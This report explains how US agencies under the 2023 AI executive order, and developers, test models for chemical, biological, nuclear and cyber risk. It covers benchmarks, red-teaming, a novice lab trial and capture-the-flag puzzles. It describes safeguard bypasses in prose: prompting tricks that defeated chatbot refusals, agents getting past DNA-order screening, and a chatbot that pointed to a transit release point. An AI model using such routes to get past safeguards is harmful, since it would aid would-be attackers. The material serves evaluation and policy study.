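# Federal testing of AI for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks: the agency mandates and their fate

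## What the 2023 order told federal agencies to test

By the autumn of 2023, the United States government needed to know which AI models could give dangerous help to someone who wanted to build a weapon of mass destruction or attack computer systems, and who in government could find out. The people who might know were spread across companies and federal agencies. Companies held the models and, as Michigan Public (2023) reported, did their own adversarial testing. The Department of Energy's laboratories had much of the government's nuclear weapons knowledge, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, had expertise in measurement and standards.

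On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order), which assigned parts of this testing to several departments. *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety* (Klare, 2023) describes it as a response to growing public anxiety after the release of ChatGPT. The order also covered many subjects other than safety, from visas to civil rights. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 actions for over 50 federal entities. The testing mandates are among the 27 requirements it lists under section 4, on safety and security. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

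### What the tests look for

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Chemical weapons poison people, biological weapons spread disease or toxins, radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and nuclear weapons cause one. The worry is that an AI model might give a would-be attacker know-how they lack, for instance by working out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing.

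With cyber risk, the model may do the attacker's work itself. A model that can read and write code can look for flaws and turn them into exploits, which are programs that use the flaws to break in. Defenders want the same skill so they can fix flaws before attackers use them.

Whether such help matters depends on what the person could have done without it. Evaluators use the term "uplift" for how much more someone can achieve with the model than with other available means, such as the internet. If a model repeats what a textbook explains just as well, the uplift is close to zero, even if the answer looks alarming.

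Red-teaming is structured adversarial testing, in which people attack a model to see what goes wrong. The order defines it broadly, covering discriminatory outputs as well as dangerous ones. Developers usually add safeguards to their models, such as training that makes a model refuse certain requests and filters that block certain answers. A red team can try to get past these safeguards to see how well they work, or test a version of the model without them to see what it could do if they failed.

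### What a president can command by order

An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies. It can set an agency a task, name the responsible official and fix a date, but it has legal effect only if it rests on the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). In the leading case, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the nation's steel mills during the Korean War. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised the seizure.

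Executive orders are also easy to undo. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces one policy that President Clinton set by order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed in 2001 and Barack Obama reversed again in 2009.

Section 13 of the 2023 order made every task subject to available appropriations, so Biden could assign work but not fund it. The same section denied outsiders any enforceable right against the government, so nobody could rely on the order to sue an agency over a missed deadline. The order's definition of "agency" excluded the independent regulatory agencies, which Biden could only encourage to take part. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, complained that understaffed agencies had to carry out the strategy because Congress had not agreed on legislation.

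Private companies are harder to reach by executive order. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* found it noteworthy that the order placed any direct obligations on them, since most of it addressed officials. To impose duties on AI developers, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that Biden used only Title VII, which covers information gathering, and not Title I, which lets a president make companies accept and prioritize contracts.

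### Which models the order covered

The central term is "dual-use foundation model". The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines it in section 3(k). Part of the definition describes the sort of model: one that learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (it learns by predicting pieces of the data, without labels that people have attached), that has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and that is applicable across a wide range of contexts. The rest concerns danger. The model must perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health, or someone must be able to modify it easily so that it does. Three examples follow:

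1. substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
2. enabling powerful offensive cyber operations, through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets;
3. evading human control or oversight by deception or obfuscation.

The list begins with "such as", so other dangers could qualify too. The first example comes close to the idea of uplift, although section 3 does not use the word.

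The definition covers a model based on what it can do, even if its developer provides it with safeguards. The reason becomes clearer in section 4.6, which discusses models whose weights (parameters) anyone can download. People can fine-tune such a model, which means training it further, or remove its safeguards. If refusals were enough to take a model outside the definition, a model able to explain how to produce a nerve agent would drop out when its developer taught it to decline, and come back in when somebody undid that training.

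The definition depends partly on how well a model performs at dangerous tasks, which nobody can tell without testing it, and Biden was still asking agencies to develop the tests. For the reporting duty, he provisionally used the computing power used in training instead (10^26 operations for most models). The definition also fits some specialised models poorly. A model trained only on genetic sequences arguably has neither broad data nor a wide range of uses, yet section 4.4 singles out models trained on biological data as a possible source of biosecurity risk.

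### The tasks and their deadlines

These are the tasks in section 4 that bear most directly on CBRN and cyber risk.

| Lead agency | Task | Legal wording | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, 4.1(a)(i) | "launching an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks" | 26 July 2024 (270 days) |
| NIST | Red-teaming guidelines for developers, 4.1(a)(ii) | "to enable developers of AI [...] to conduct AI red-teaming tests" | 26 July 2024 (270 days) |
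| Department of Energy | Evaluation tools and testbeds, 4.1(b) | "develop and [...] implement a plan" | 26 July 2024 (270 days) |
| Department of Commerce | Company reports, 4.2(a) | "shall require" companies to provide "information, reports, or records" | 28 January 2024 (90 days) |
| Agencies responsible for critical infrastructure | Risk assessments by sector, 4.3(a)(i) | "an assessment of potential risks related to the use of AI" | 28 January 2024 (90 days), then at least yearly |
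| Departments of Defense and Homeland Security | Pilot projects using AI for cyber defence, 4.3(b) | "to aid in the discovery and remediation of vulnerabilities" | 27 April 2024 (180 days); reports 26 July 2024 |
| Department of Homeland Security | Evaluation of AI misuse for CBRN threats, 4.4(a)(i) | "evaluate the potential for AI to be misused" | 27 April 2024 (180 days) |
| Department of Defense | Biosecurity study by the National Academies, 4.4(a)(ii) | "shall enter into a contract" | 27 February 2024 (120 days), for the contract |
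| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, 4.4(b)(i) | "to encourage providers" to screen | 27 April 2024 (180 days) |
| Department of Homeland Security | Framework for stress-testing that screening, 4.4(b)(iv) | "structured evaluation and stress testing" | 24 October 2024 (180 days after the screening framework) |

The order was in force for 448 days, from 30 October 2023 until its revocation on 20 January 2025. A 270-day deadline fell on 26 July 2024, so an agency that delivered on that day had 178 days left before the mandate ended. Tasks that depended on other tasks had less time left. On Harris and Jaikaran's calendar, agencies had until 22 January 2025, two days after the revocation, to review their own data holdings for material that could assist with CBRN weapons.

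Section 4.1(a) told NIST to write a companion for generative AI to its existing AI Risk Management Framework and to start work on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. The benchmarks were to focus on abilities that could cause harm, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST also had to write procedures for developers to red-team AI, except AI inside national security systems. The section did not tell NIST itself to red-team a company's model.

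Section 4.1(b) required the Secretary of Energy to plan and, as far as law and funding allowed, build tools to detect whether a model's outputs might represent nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. The list does not name radiological weapons. The tools had to account for "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do, which was sensible because a test designed for current models may be too easy for later ones. The department also had to provide testbeds, which are facilities for rigorous and repeatable testing, and develop guardrails to reduce the risks it found.

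Section 4.3 deals with computer security, but little of it concerns the hacking ability of new models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, coordinated yearly assessments of how using AI in sectors such as energy or finance might make those sectors more vulnerable to failure or attack. In the pilot projects, Defense and Homeland Security tried out AI as a tool for finding and fixing flaws in government systems. Section 4 relied on NIST's benchmarks and the companies' own reports to address whether a model could mount an attack. It gave no task by name to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

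Section 4.4 covers CBRN weapons, with a stated focus on biological ones. Homeland Security had the lead and was to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN threats, consider how AI could help counter them, and report to the president on which types of model posed a risk. It was to consult the Secretary of Energy and the White House science office. The Department of Energy's *Innovation, Safety, and Security* (2023), published the day after the signing, reverses these roles, with Energy and the science office evaluating the threat in consultation with Homeland Security. This may just be loose drafting, but it suggests how easily both departments could think of the work as theirs.

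Under section 4.4, the Department of Defense had to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a body of independent scientific advisers. The study had to cover how AI could increase biosecurity risks and how it could reduce them, as well as the security implications of training models on government-held biological data. Harris and Jaikaran list the study as due on 27 February 2024, but in the Federal Register text that is the deadline for signing the contract, and the study itself has no deadline.

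The remaining biosecurity tasks concern companies that make DNA and RNA to order. A design for a pathogen is of little use to someone who cannot obtain the genetic material, so the order's drafters wanted these suppliers to check who their customers were and what they were buying. Homeland Security's "stress testing" is one of these tasks. It tests whether a supplier's screening catches dangerous purchases, and it need not involve an AI model.

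### Building a test, running it and reporting it

People use "testing" for three activities that the order treated quite differently. The first is building a test, for example by writing questions about handling a dangerous pathogen and deciding what a good answer would be. This requires expertise in pathogens but no company's cooperation. The second is running the test, which means putting the questions to a particular model and scoring its answers. This requires access to the model, perhaps in a version without safeguards. The third is reporting, in which a company that has run such a test on its own model gives the results to the government. The officials who read the results don't need access to the model.

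Most of the federal testing work in section 4 consisted of developing ways to test AI, such as NIST's benchmarks and red-teaming guidelines and the Department of Energy's tools and testbeds. Biden presumably expected someone to use the tools, but section 4.1(b) describes how to develop them and gives no schedule for applying them to any company's models.

Section 4.4(a)(i) comes closest to an instruction to run tests. It required Homeland Security to consult experts, including outside model evaluators, "to evaluate AI model capabilities to present CBRN threats". The phrase could mean hands-on trials, but a department short of time and model access could also satisfy it by asking knowledgeable people for their judgement. Section 4 did not entitle any agency to demand a copy of a model or a login to it, and it did not mention the AI Safety Institute, the testing unit that Commerce founded soon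 afterwards.

This gap was probably more than an oversight. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that the Defense Production Act does not empower the government to compel companies to disclose their models to it, and that the leading laboratories give Commerce their models for testing voluntarily. If this is right, Biden could not have ordered companies to submit models for federal testing without a new statute.

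The order bound companies through its reporting requirements. Under section 4.2(a), Commerce had to require developers of potential dual-use foundation models to disclose their training plans, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until that guidance existed, companies had to include the results of any red-teaming they had already done on four subjects: biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The interim list omitted chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and companies that had done no testing had no results to report. It is debatable whether the later requirement to report tests based on NIST's guidance would have amounted to a duty to test.

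Commentators have often conflated the three activities. Ball and Frazier themselves write that Biden used the act "to require AI model testing". Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order* (2023) called the testing requirements the order's most stringent provision and described the tests companies would report as "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized". Those adjectives come from section 2, which sets out policy for agencies, and do not appear in the reporting rule.

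### No approval before release

A more consequential misreading was that companies now needed the government's permission to release a model. On the day of the signing, the law firm Ballard Spahr told clients in *Executive Order Allows Federal Government to Regulate AI Models* (2023) that the government could enforce requirements on models before anyone used them. Good Morning America went further and reported that the government could force a company to improve or abandon a product after a worrying test result.

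The White House fact sheet *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) presented the sharing of test results as a central measure. The fuller passage that The Markup (2023) reproduced added that the measures would make systems safe "before companies make them public". A reader could fairly conclude from this wording that someone in government would check the systems.

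Section 4.2 requires companies to provide information "on an ongoing basis", which is looser than the duty to report before release that Scientific American and Michigan Public both described. It sets no pass mark or waiting period and gives no official the power to block a release. A company could report a disturbing test result to the Commerce Department and release the model the same day without breaching the section. *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, published by AI Snake Oil, a newsletter sceptical of licensing, noted that the order had no licensing requirements and judged it good news, on balance, for open models.

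Officials might still have pressured a company in private. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, on how potential authority can give officials enough leverage without anyone invoking the law. But the order gave them no power of approval to use as leverage. Biden's instructions to Homeland Security in section 4.4 also suggest this, because they required the department's report on CBRN risks to recommend how the government might regulate or oversee the training, deployment, publication or use of dangerous models, including any requirements for safety evaluations.

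## How a model is tested for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

The 2023 order required the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate whether people could misuse AI to make CBRN weapons, but did not specify how. Nobody can run the most direct experiment, which would be to give a model to people who want to build such a weapon and see how far they get, so evaluators combine several weaker kinds of evidence. They decide which attackers they are worried about, ask the model expert-written questions, have specialists grade its longer work, have experienced people probe it for dangerous help, and occasionally watch novices use it in a laboratory. Somebody then has to judge whether the results show a danger that calls for stronger protection.

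### Choosing an attacker to worry about

Evaluators start with a threat model, a description of who might carry out an attack and which part of the work an AI model could make easier. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* lists some of the hard parts of making a biological weapon, such as obtaining the organism, growing it, keeping it stable and deploying it. She thinks language models already help with research and planning, but that most of the later work depends on equipment and hands-on skill. An evaluator who agrees would spend much more time testing whether a model can help someone whose experiment has failed than whether it can recite facts about a pathogen.

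Most public studies test novices, because the fear is that AI could greatly increase the small number of people able to make such a weapon. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who worries that renting a powerful model "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, finding that a model gives novices little help is weak evidence that it would give little help to people with that training.

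### Questions written by experts

Question sets are the cheapest way to gather evidence. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed with several partners, is widely used in biology. Its 322 questions are about experiments that have gone wrong. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, a typical question describes a virus culture, its conditions and what the researcher has seen so far, and asks for the most likely problem. The question writers wanted questions that a search engine could not answer, including some on know-how that scientists pass on in person and may never publish.

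Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% in 2025. o3 outscored 94% of the virologists, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The latest models score 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

Question sets are easy to repeat, so they are good for comparing models and noticing change. A low score is also fairly informative, since a model that cannot diagnose a failed experiment is unlikely to help a novice fix one. A high score is harder to interpret, because the question writer has already worked out which details matter, and a novice in the lab may not know what to describe. Novices who took the virology test with the help of language models scored 28%, about half of what the latest models score alone.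 The models may not have been the same in both cases, but it seems that much of a model's ability does not reach the user.

Question sets also become less useful over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a 2026 study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide new information about AI models. The tasks that are still informative are difficult, and recent models have improved most on those. The study used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together.

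The results for chemistry are similar. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that every frontier model tested scored well above the expert baseline of 43.3% on the chemistry part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

### DualChem

In October 2026, Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. It made DualChem with the Commerce testing centre at NIST, which began as the AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject.

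DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts curated the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. A chemist might ask them for legitimate reasons, but the answers could also be misused. Most earlier benchmarks used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognize.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models typically answered around 50% correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. They also rated how serious the possible misuse was, and their ratings often differed from the experts'. Even when a model rated a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but she found no such pattern.

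This is a reason to doubt that models weigh risks well, but not every answer was necessarily a mistake. A model that refused all dual-use chemistry would be useless to chemists. A better test of the safeguards would be whether models refuse the questions experts consider most dangerous, but Scale's published figures do not include that breakdown.

DualChem also can't measure uplift by itself. Sehwag said her team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get, but the scores come from models answering alone, with no novices and no comparison group using the internet. FedScoop defines uplift as help beyond the person's existing knowledge. That standard is much easier to meet than help beyond what the person could find online, and a chemistry textbook would meet it.

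### Why the questions stay secret

Scale has kept DualChem's questions private. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, explained that models learn widely distributed tests and "overfit" to them. Questions and answers posted online can end up in the training data without any cheating by the developer, and a high score may then reflect memory instead of skill.

Weapons questions are also dangerous to publish, because an attacker could learn from a good set with an answer key which difficulties matter and how to get past them. Evaluators therefore tend to publish the test's design and scores but withhold the questions and answers.

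Outsiders cannot check whether DualChem's questions are really dual-use or whether the answer key is right. The figures are Scale's own, and Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests for the government in any other domain, so it has a commercial interest in how useful this one looks. The Commerce testing centre could reduce the problem by letting independent chemists inspect a sample of the questions and answers under a confidentiality agreement.

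### Longer tasks and specialist graders

Evaluators set long-form tasks because a real project requires hundreds of decisions that fit together, and a single question tests only one. In these tasks, a model, or a person using one, writes a complete plan, and specialists mark it against a rubric (a list of things a sound plan must contain). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments.

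The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a recent example. Novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either Reflection's Beam model or a rival model, Kimi K3, and no other source. The rubric listed 14 elements that a plan would need to succeed in a laboratory. Nobody carried out the plans, so the exercise could not show whether they would have worked. A rubric score can also overstate how good a plan is, because a plan with 13 of the 14 elements looks nearly complete but might fail without the missing one.

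Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, which is a stronger claim than the trial's design can support. The trial compared two models with each other, and the sample was small with one large outlier. A small gap between the models would be equally consistent with both helping a great deal, unless the plans were poor in absolute terms. To measure uplift over the internet alone, Reflection would have needed a group with internet access and no model.

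Some newer tests leave the human out and give the work to an agent, a model that uses software tools and carries out a series of steps by itself. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) set agents three tasks: writing code for laboratory robots that handle liquids, designing DNA fragments, and getting past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three. The team also ran scripts from one OpenAI model on a real robot, which assembled DNA with the expected sequences.

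That last experiment shows how a robot could do some of the skilled work needed to turn a plan into a physical result. But it covers only one short stage of laboratory work, and an attacker would need both the robot and a laboratory.

### Red-teaming, with and without safeguards

Unlike a fixed test, a red-teamer can follow up a vague answer, rephrase a refused request or notice alarming information that nobody asked for. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the New York Times, describes a chatbot test that the Stanford microbiologist David Relman carried out for a company. The model described how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and pointed out a weakness in a transit system where someone could release it, answering questions that Relman said he "hadn't thought to ask".

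Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such outputs reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Red-teaming alone can't settle this disagreement, because it has no comparison group. Relman could recognise a good answer and steer the model towards a better one, and a novice might have done neither. But the model produced some of the worst material without steering, so his skill cannot account for all of it.

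To measure what a model can do, evaluators prefer to test a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal doesn't show what the model knows. Refusals can also be bypassed. SFist reports that known prompting tricks got sensitive information out of some chatbots, and one expert compared their protections to a flimsy fence.

Testing a model's safeguards is separate from testing its capabilities. The *BioTIER* benchmark (2026) tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that two Qwen models refused only about a third of the harmful prompts in a similar chemistry test. Evaluators need both kinds of result because a capable model with strong safeguards may be safer to release than a weaker model with none.

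### Nuclear and radiological tests

Much of the science relevant to biological and chemical weapons is public, and a company can hire people who know it. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about how to design and make nuclear weapons is secret by default, whoever produces it, until the government decides to release it. Without access to that information, a company's staff could not reliably tell whether a model's answer to a nuclear weapon-design problem was correct.

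Anyone who saw which of a model's answers an expert had marked as correct would learn something about real weapons, so the people who write the questions and grade the answers need security clearances. In the United States, the natural place to find such people is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons.

Less of the science behind radiological weapons is secret, because hospitals and industry routinely use radioactive materials. But a tester also has to know which materials an attacker could realistically obtain and how much harm they would do, and officials have good reason to keep those assessments secret. As a result, the public has far less evidence about nuclear and radiological uplift than about biological uplift.

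### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The strongest public evidence on uplift in a physical laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous content) switched off.

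The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks. The researchers chose harmless materials, but the tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three tasks formed the core sequence: keeping cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out the method and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

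Before anyone started, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

### What the null result leaves open

This result does not prove that the models gave no help, as a confidence interval shows. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. The counts in the paper are enough to calculate it.

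The calculation begins with a range for each group. With so few successes the usual textbook formula is unreliable, so Hong and colleagues used Wilson's method. For a share *p* in a group of *n* people, with *z* = 1.96, the limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Group | Completed the core tasks | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet and AI models | 4 of 77 | 5.2% | 2.0% to 12.6% |
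| Internet only | 5 of 76 | 6.6% | 2.8% to 14.5% |

The difference between the groups is −1.4 percentage points. To get its interval, Newcombe's method combines the distances between each share and its own limits:

- **Lower limit:** the AI group's share is 3.2 points above its lower limit, and the internet group's share is 7.9 points below its upper limit. √(3.2² + 7.9²) is about 8.5, and −1.4 − 8.5 = −9.9.
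- **Upper limit:** the AI group's share is 7.4 points below its upper limit, and the internet group's share is 3.7 points above its lower limit. √(7.4² + 3.7²) is about 8.3, and −1.4 + 8.3 = 6.9.

The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI models lowering the completion rate by 9.9 points to raising it by 6.9 points, the same limits that the paper reports. If the internet group's true rate is 6.6%, a gain of 6.9 points would roughly double it, to 13.5%. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that one or two lucky participants can change the result.

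The trial did rule out some large effects when measured in percentage points. The researchers had planned for models to raise completion from 18.8% to 40.4%, and a survey of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted a rise from 12% to 27%. Those gains of 21.6 and 15 points are well outside the interval for the difference between the groups. But both are also slightly more than a doubling, which the trial does not rule out, because the paper's interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The tasks were much harder than anyone had predicted, and when hardly anyone succeeds, even doubling the rate adds only a few successes.

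Hong and colleagues also calculated the trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect. If AI models doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this one would detect the effect about 36% of the time, rising to about 73% if they tripled the odds.

The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and lower values, which would mean that AI makes success less likely. The model gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the core sequence of three tasks, it estimates a ratio of only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, rather than the nearly threefold ratio that multiplying the single-task ratio across three tasks would give. The researchers chose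 the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance.

Other results point towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner on average. The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. On 21 of them, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet group. An attacker who gets further but still fails might eventually succeed with more time or more attempts.

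The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials covertly or join the stages into one project. The researchers say their results are not a worst-case estimate.

### Whether question scores predict danger

The trial intensified a dispute about the question sets. Novices in the AI group could use models including o3, which had beaten nearly all the virologists at troubleshooting, but they did no better on the core tasks than the novices who didn't have it.

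Sceptics explain this with tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing the work. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting DNA or RNA into cells. Consistent with this explanation, both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. Olvera adds that every step has to succeed. Seven steps with a 50% chance each give an overall chance below 1%, so she argues that help with some of them still leaves the overall odds extremely low.

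Her arithmetic is right, but it can support a more worrying conclusion. Suppose a model raised the chance of success at three of the seven steps from 50% to 75%. The overall chance would rise from about 0.8% to 2.6%. Any one attacker would still be likely to fail, but the expected number of successes would more than triple, which matters most if many people try.

The trial's transcripts provide a second reply to the sceptics. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that the models frequently gave participants incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Tacit knowledge was therefore not the only barrier. This matters for predictions because a better chatbot can correct such advice, even though it cannot improve someone's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026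 give more accurate advice than those from mid-2025.

Their finding also raises doubts about the question sets. If models that outscored experts on written problems kept giving bad advice to real users, the problems must have missed something about real use. Hong and colleagues suggest that expert-written questions contain technical terms and details that a novice would not supply, and that novices cannot tell when an answer is wrong. They also suspect that their participants did not use the models as well as they could have, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use would not necessarily have helped.

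Novices seem to gain much more from language models when the whole task takes place on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study with eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks, in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Written tests may therefore be a poor guide to laboratory work, even if they are a decent guide to digital work. Developers are trying to make the tests more realistic. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because the tidy charts and images in scientific papers may hide the ambiguity of everyday laboratory results.

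The evidence supports treating a high question score as a reason to run a human trial, but not as a measure of danger. Trials can be slow, however. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and by then the companies had released newer models. A question set takes far less time to run, so officials who need an answer before a release will usually have to rely on it, even though it is less realistic.

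### Judging the results against a threshold

After testing, the large developers use thresholds to turn the evidence into a decision. Each threshold is a written description of a dangerous ability and of the protections the company will apply once a model has it. Anthropic has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons and for novel ones, and it has concluded that its models have reached the threshold for known weapons. In its June 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that neither model had crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

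A model can reach a threshold without proof that it provides uplift. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. Hong and colleagues' main result does not prove that AI models help novices make a virus, but it also does not rule out that they double the success rate. Based on that result, a company that had to rule out uplift would take precautions, while one that waited for proof of uplift would not.

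The result also depends on what the company compares its model with. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3 to measure marginal risk, the danger that releasing Beam would add given that Kimi K3 already exists. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is freely available. But if every developer compares its new model with the latest one on the market, each increase in risk can look small while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. To detect that growth, evaluators would have to use a fixed comparison, such as a group of novices with the internet and no AI, and repeat the trial as models improve.

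## How a model is tested for the ability to attack computer systems

Evaluators can test a model's ability to attack computers more directly than its ability to help make a weapon. They can build a copy of a company's network, tell the model to break in and see whether it succeeds. But realistic copies take months to build, so evaluators also use simpler tests, the simplest being exam questions.

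### Questions and puzzles

Knowledge tests consist of questions about computer security. WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, has a cybersecurity part as well as a chemistry part. The score is the share of correct answers. The model needs no tools and very little computing, and evaluators can set a human baseline by giving security specialists the same questions. But these tests measure only what a model knows. Mathur points out in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a model can know about cybersecurity and still struggle when it has to make a series of decisions on its own.

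Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, once also the initials of the Commerce testing centre in the United States) has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. It started with "chat-based probing" and moved on to capture-the-flag puzzles, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In these puzzles, the evaluators hide a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness. The model has to find the weakness and use it to get the flag. The score is the share of attempts that succeed.

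To attempt a puzzle, a model has to run programs and read the results. Evaluators therefore connect it to a computer through a scaffold, software that passes on the model's commands and returns the output. They also limit computing by capping the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allows up to 2.5 million tokens per run on its two easier levels and up to 50 million on its practitioner and expert levels. No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

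The human baseline for this kind of task is usually the time an expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in one suite and used experts' estimates for the rest. Those estimates may be wrong, and other experts might have been faster or slower than the ones timed. Time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model, because models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly and have little trouble with others that people find difficult.

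One important reason a puzzle is easier than a real attack is that the puzzle is certain to contain a weakness, because somebody put it there.

### Flaws in real software

Evaluators can remove that advantage by testing the model on software that people actually use. They may score the model by the number of flaws it finds or the number of targets for which it produces a working exploit. Working exploits are better evidence, since a model can report a flaw that turns out to be harmless or imaginary.

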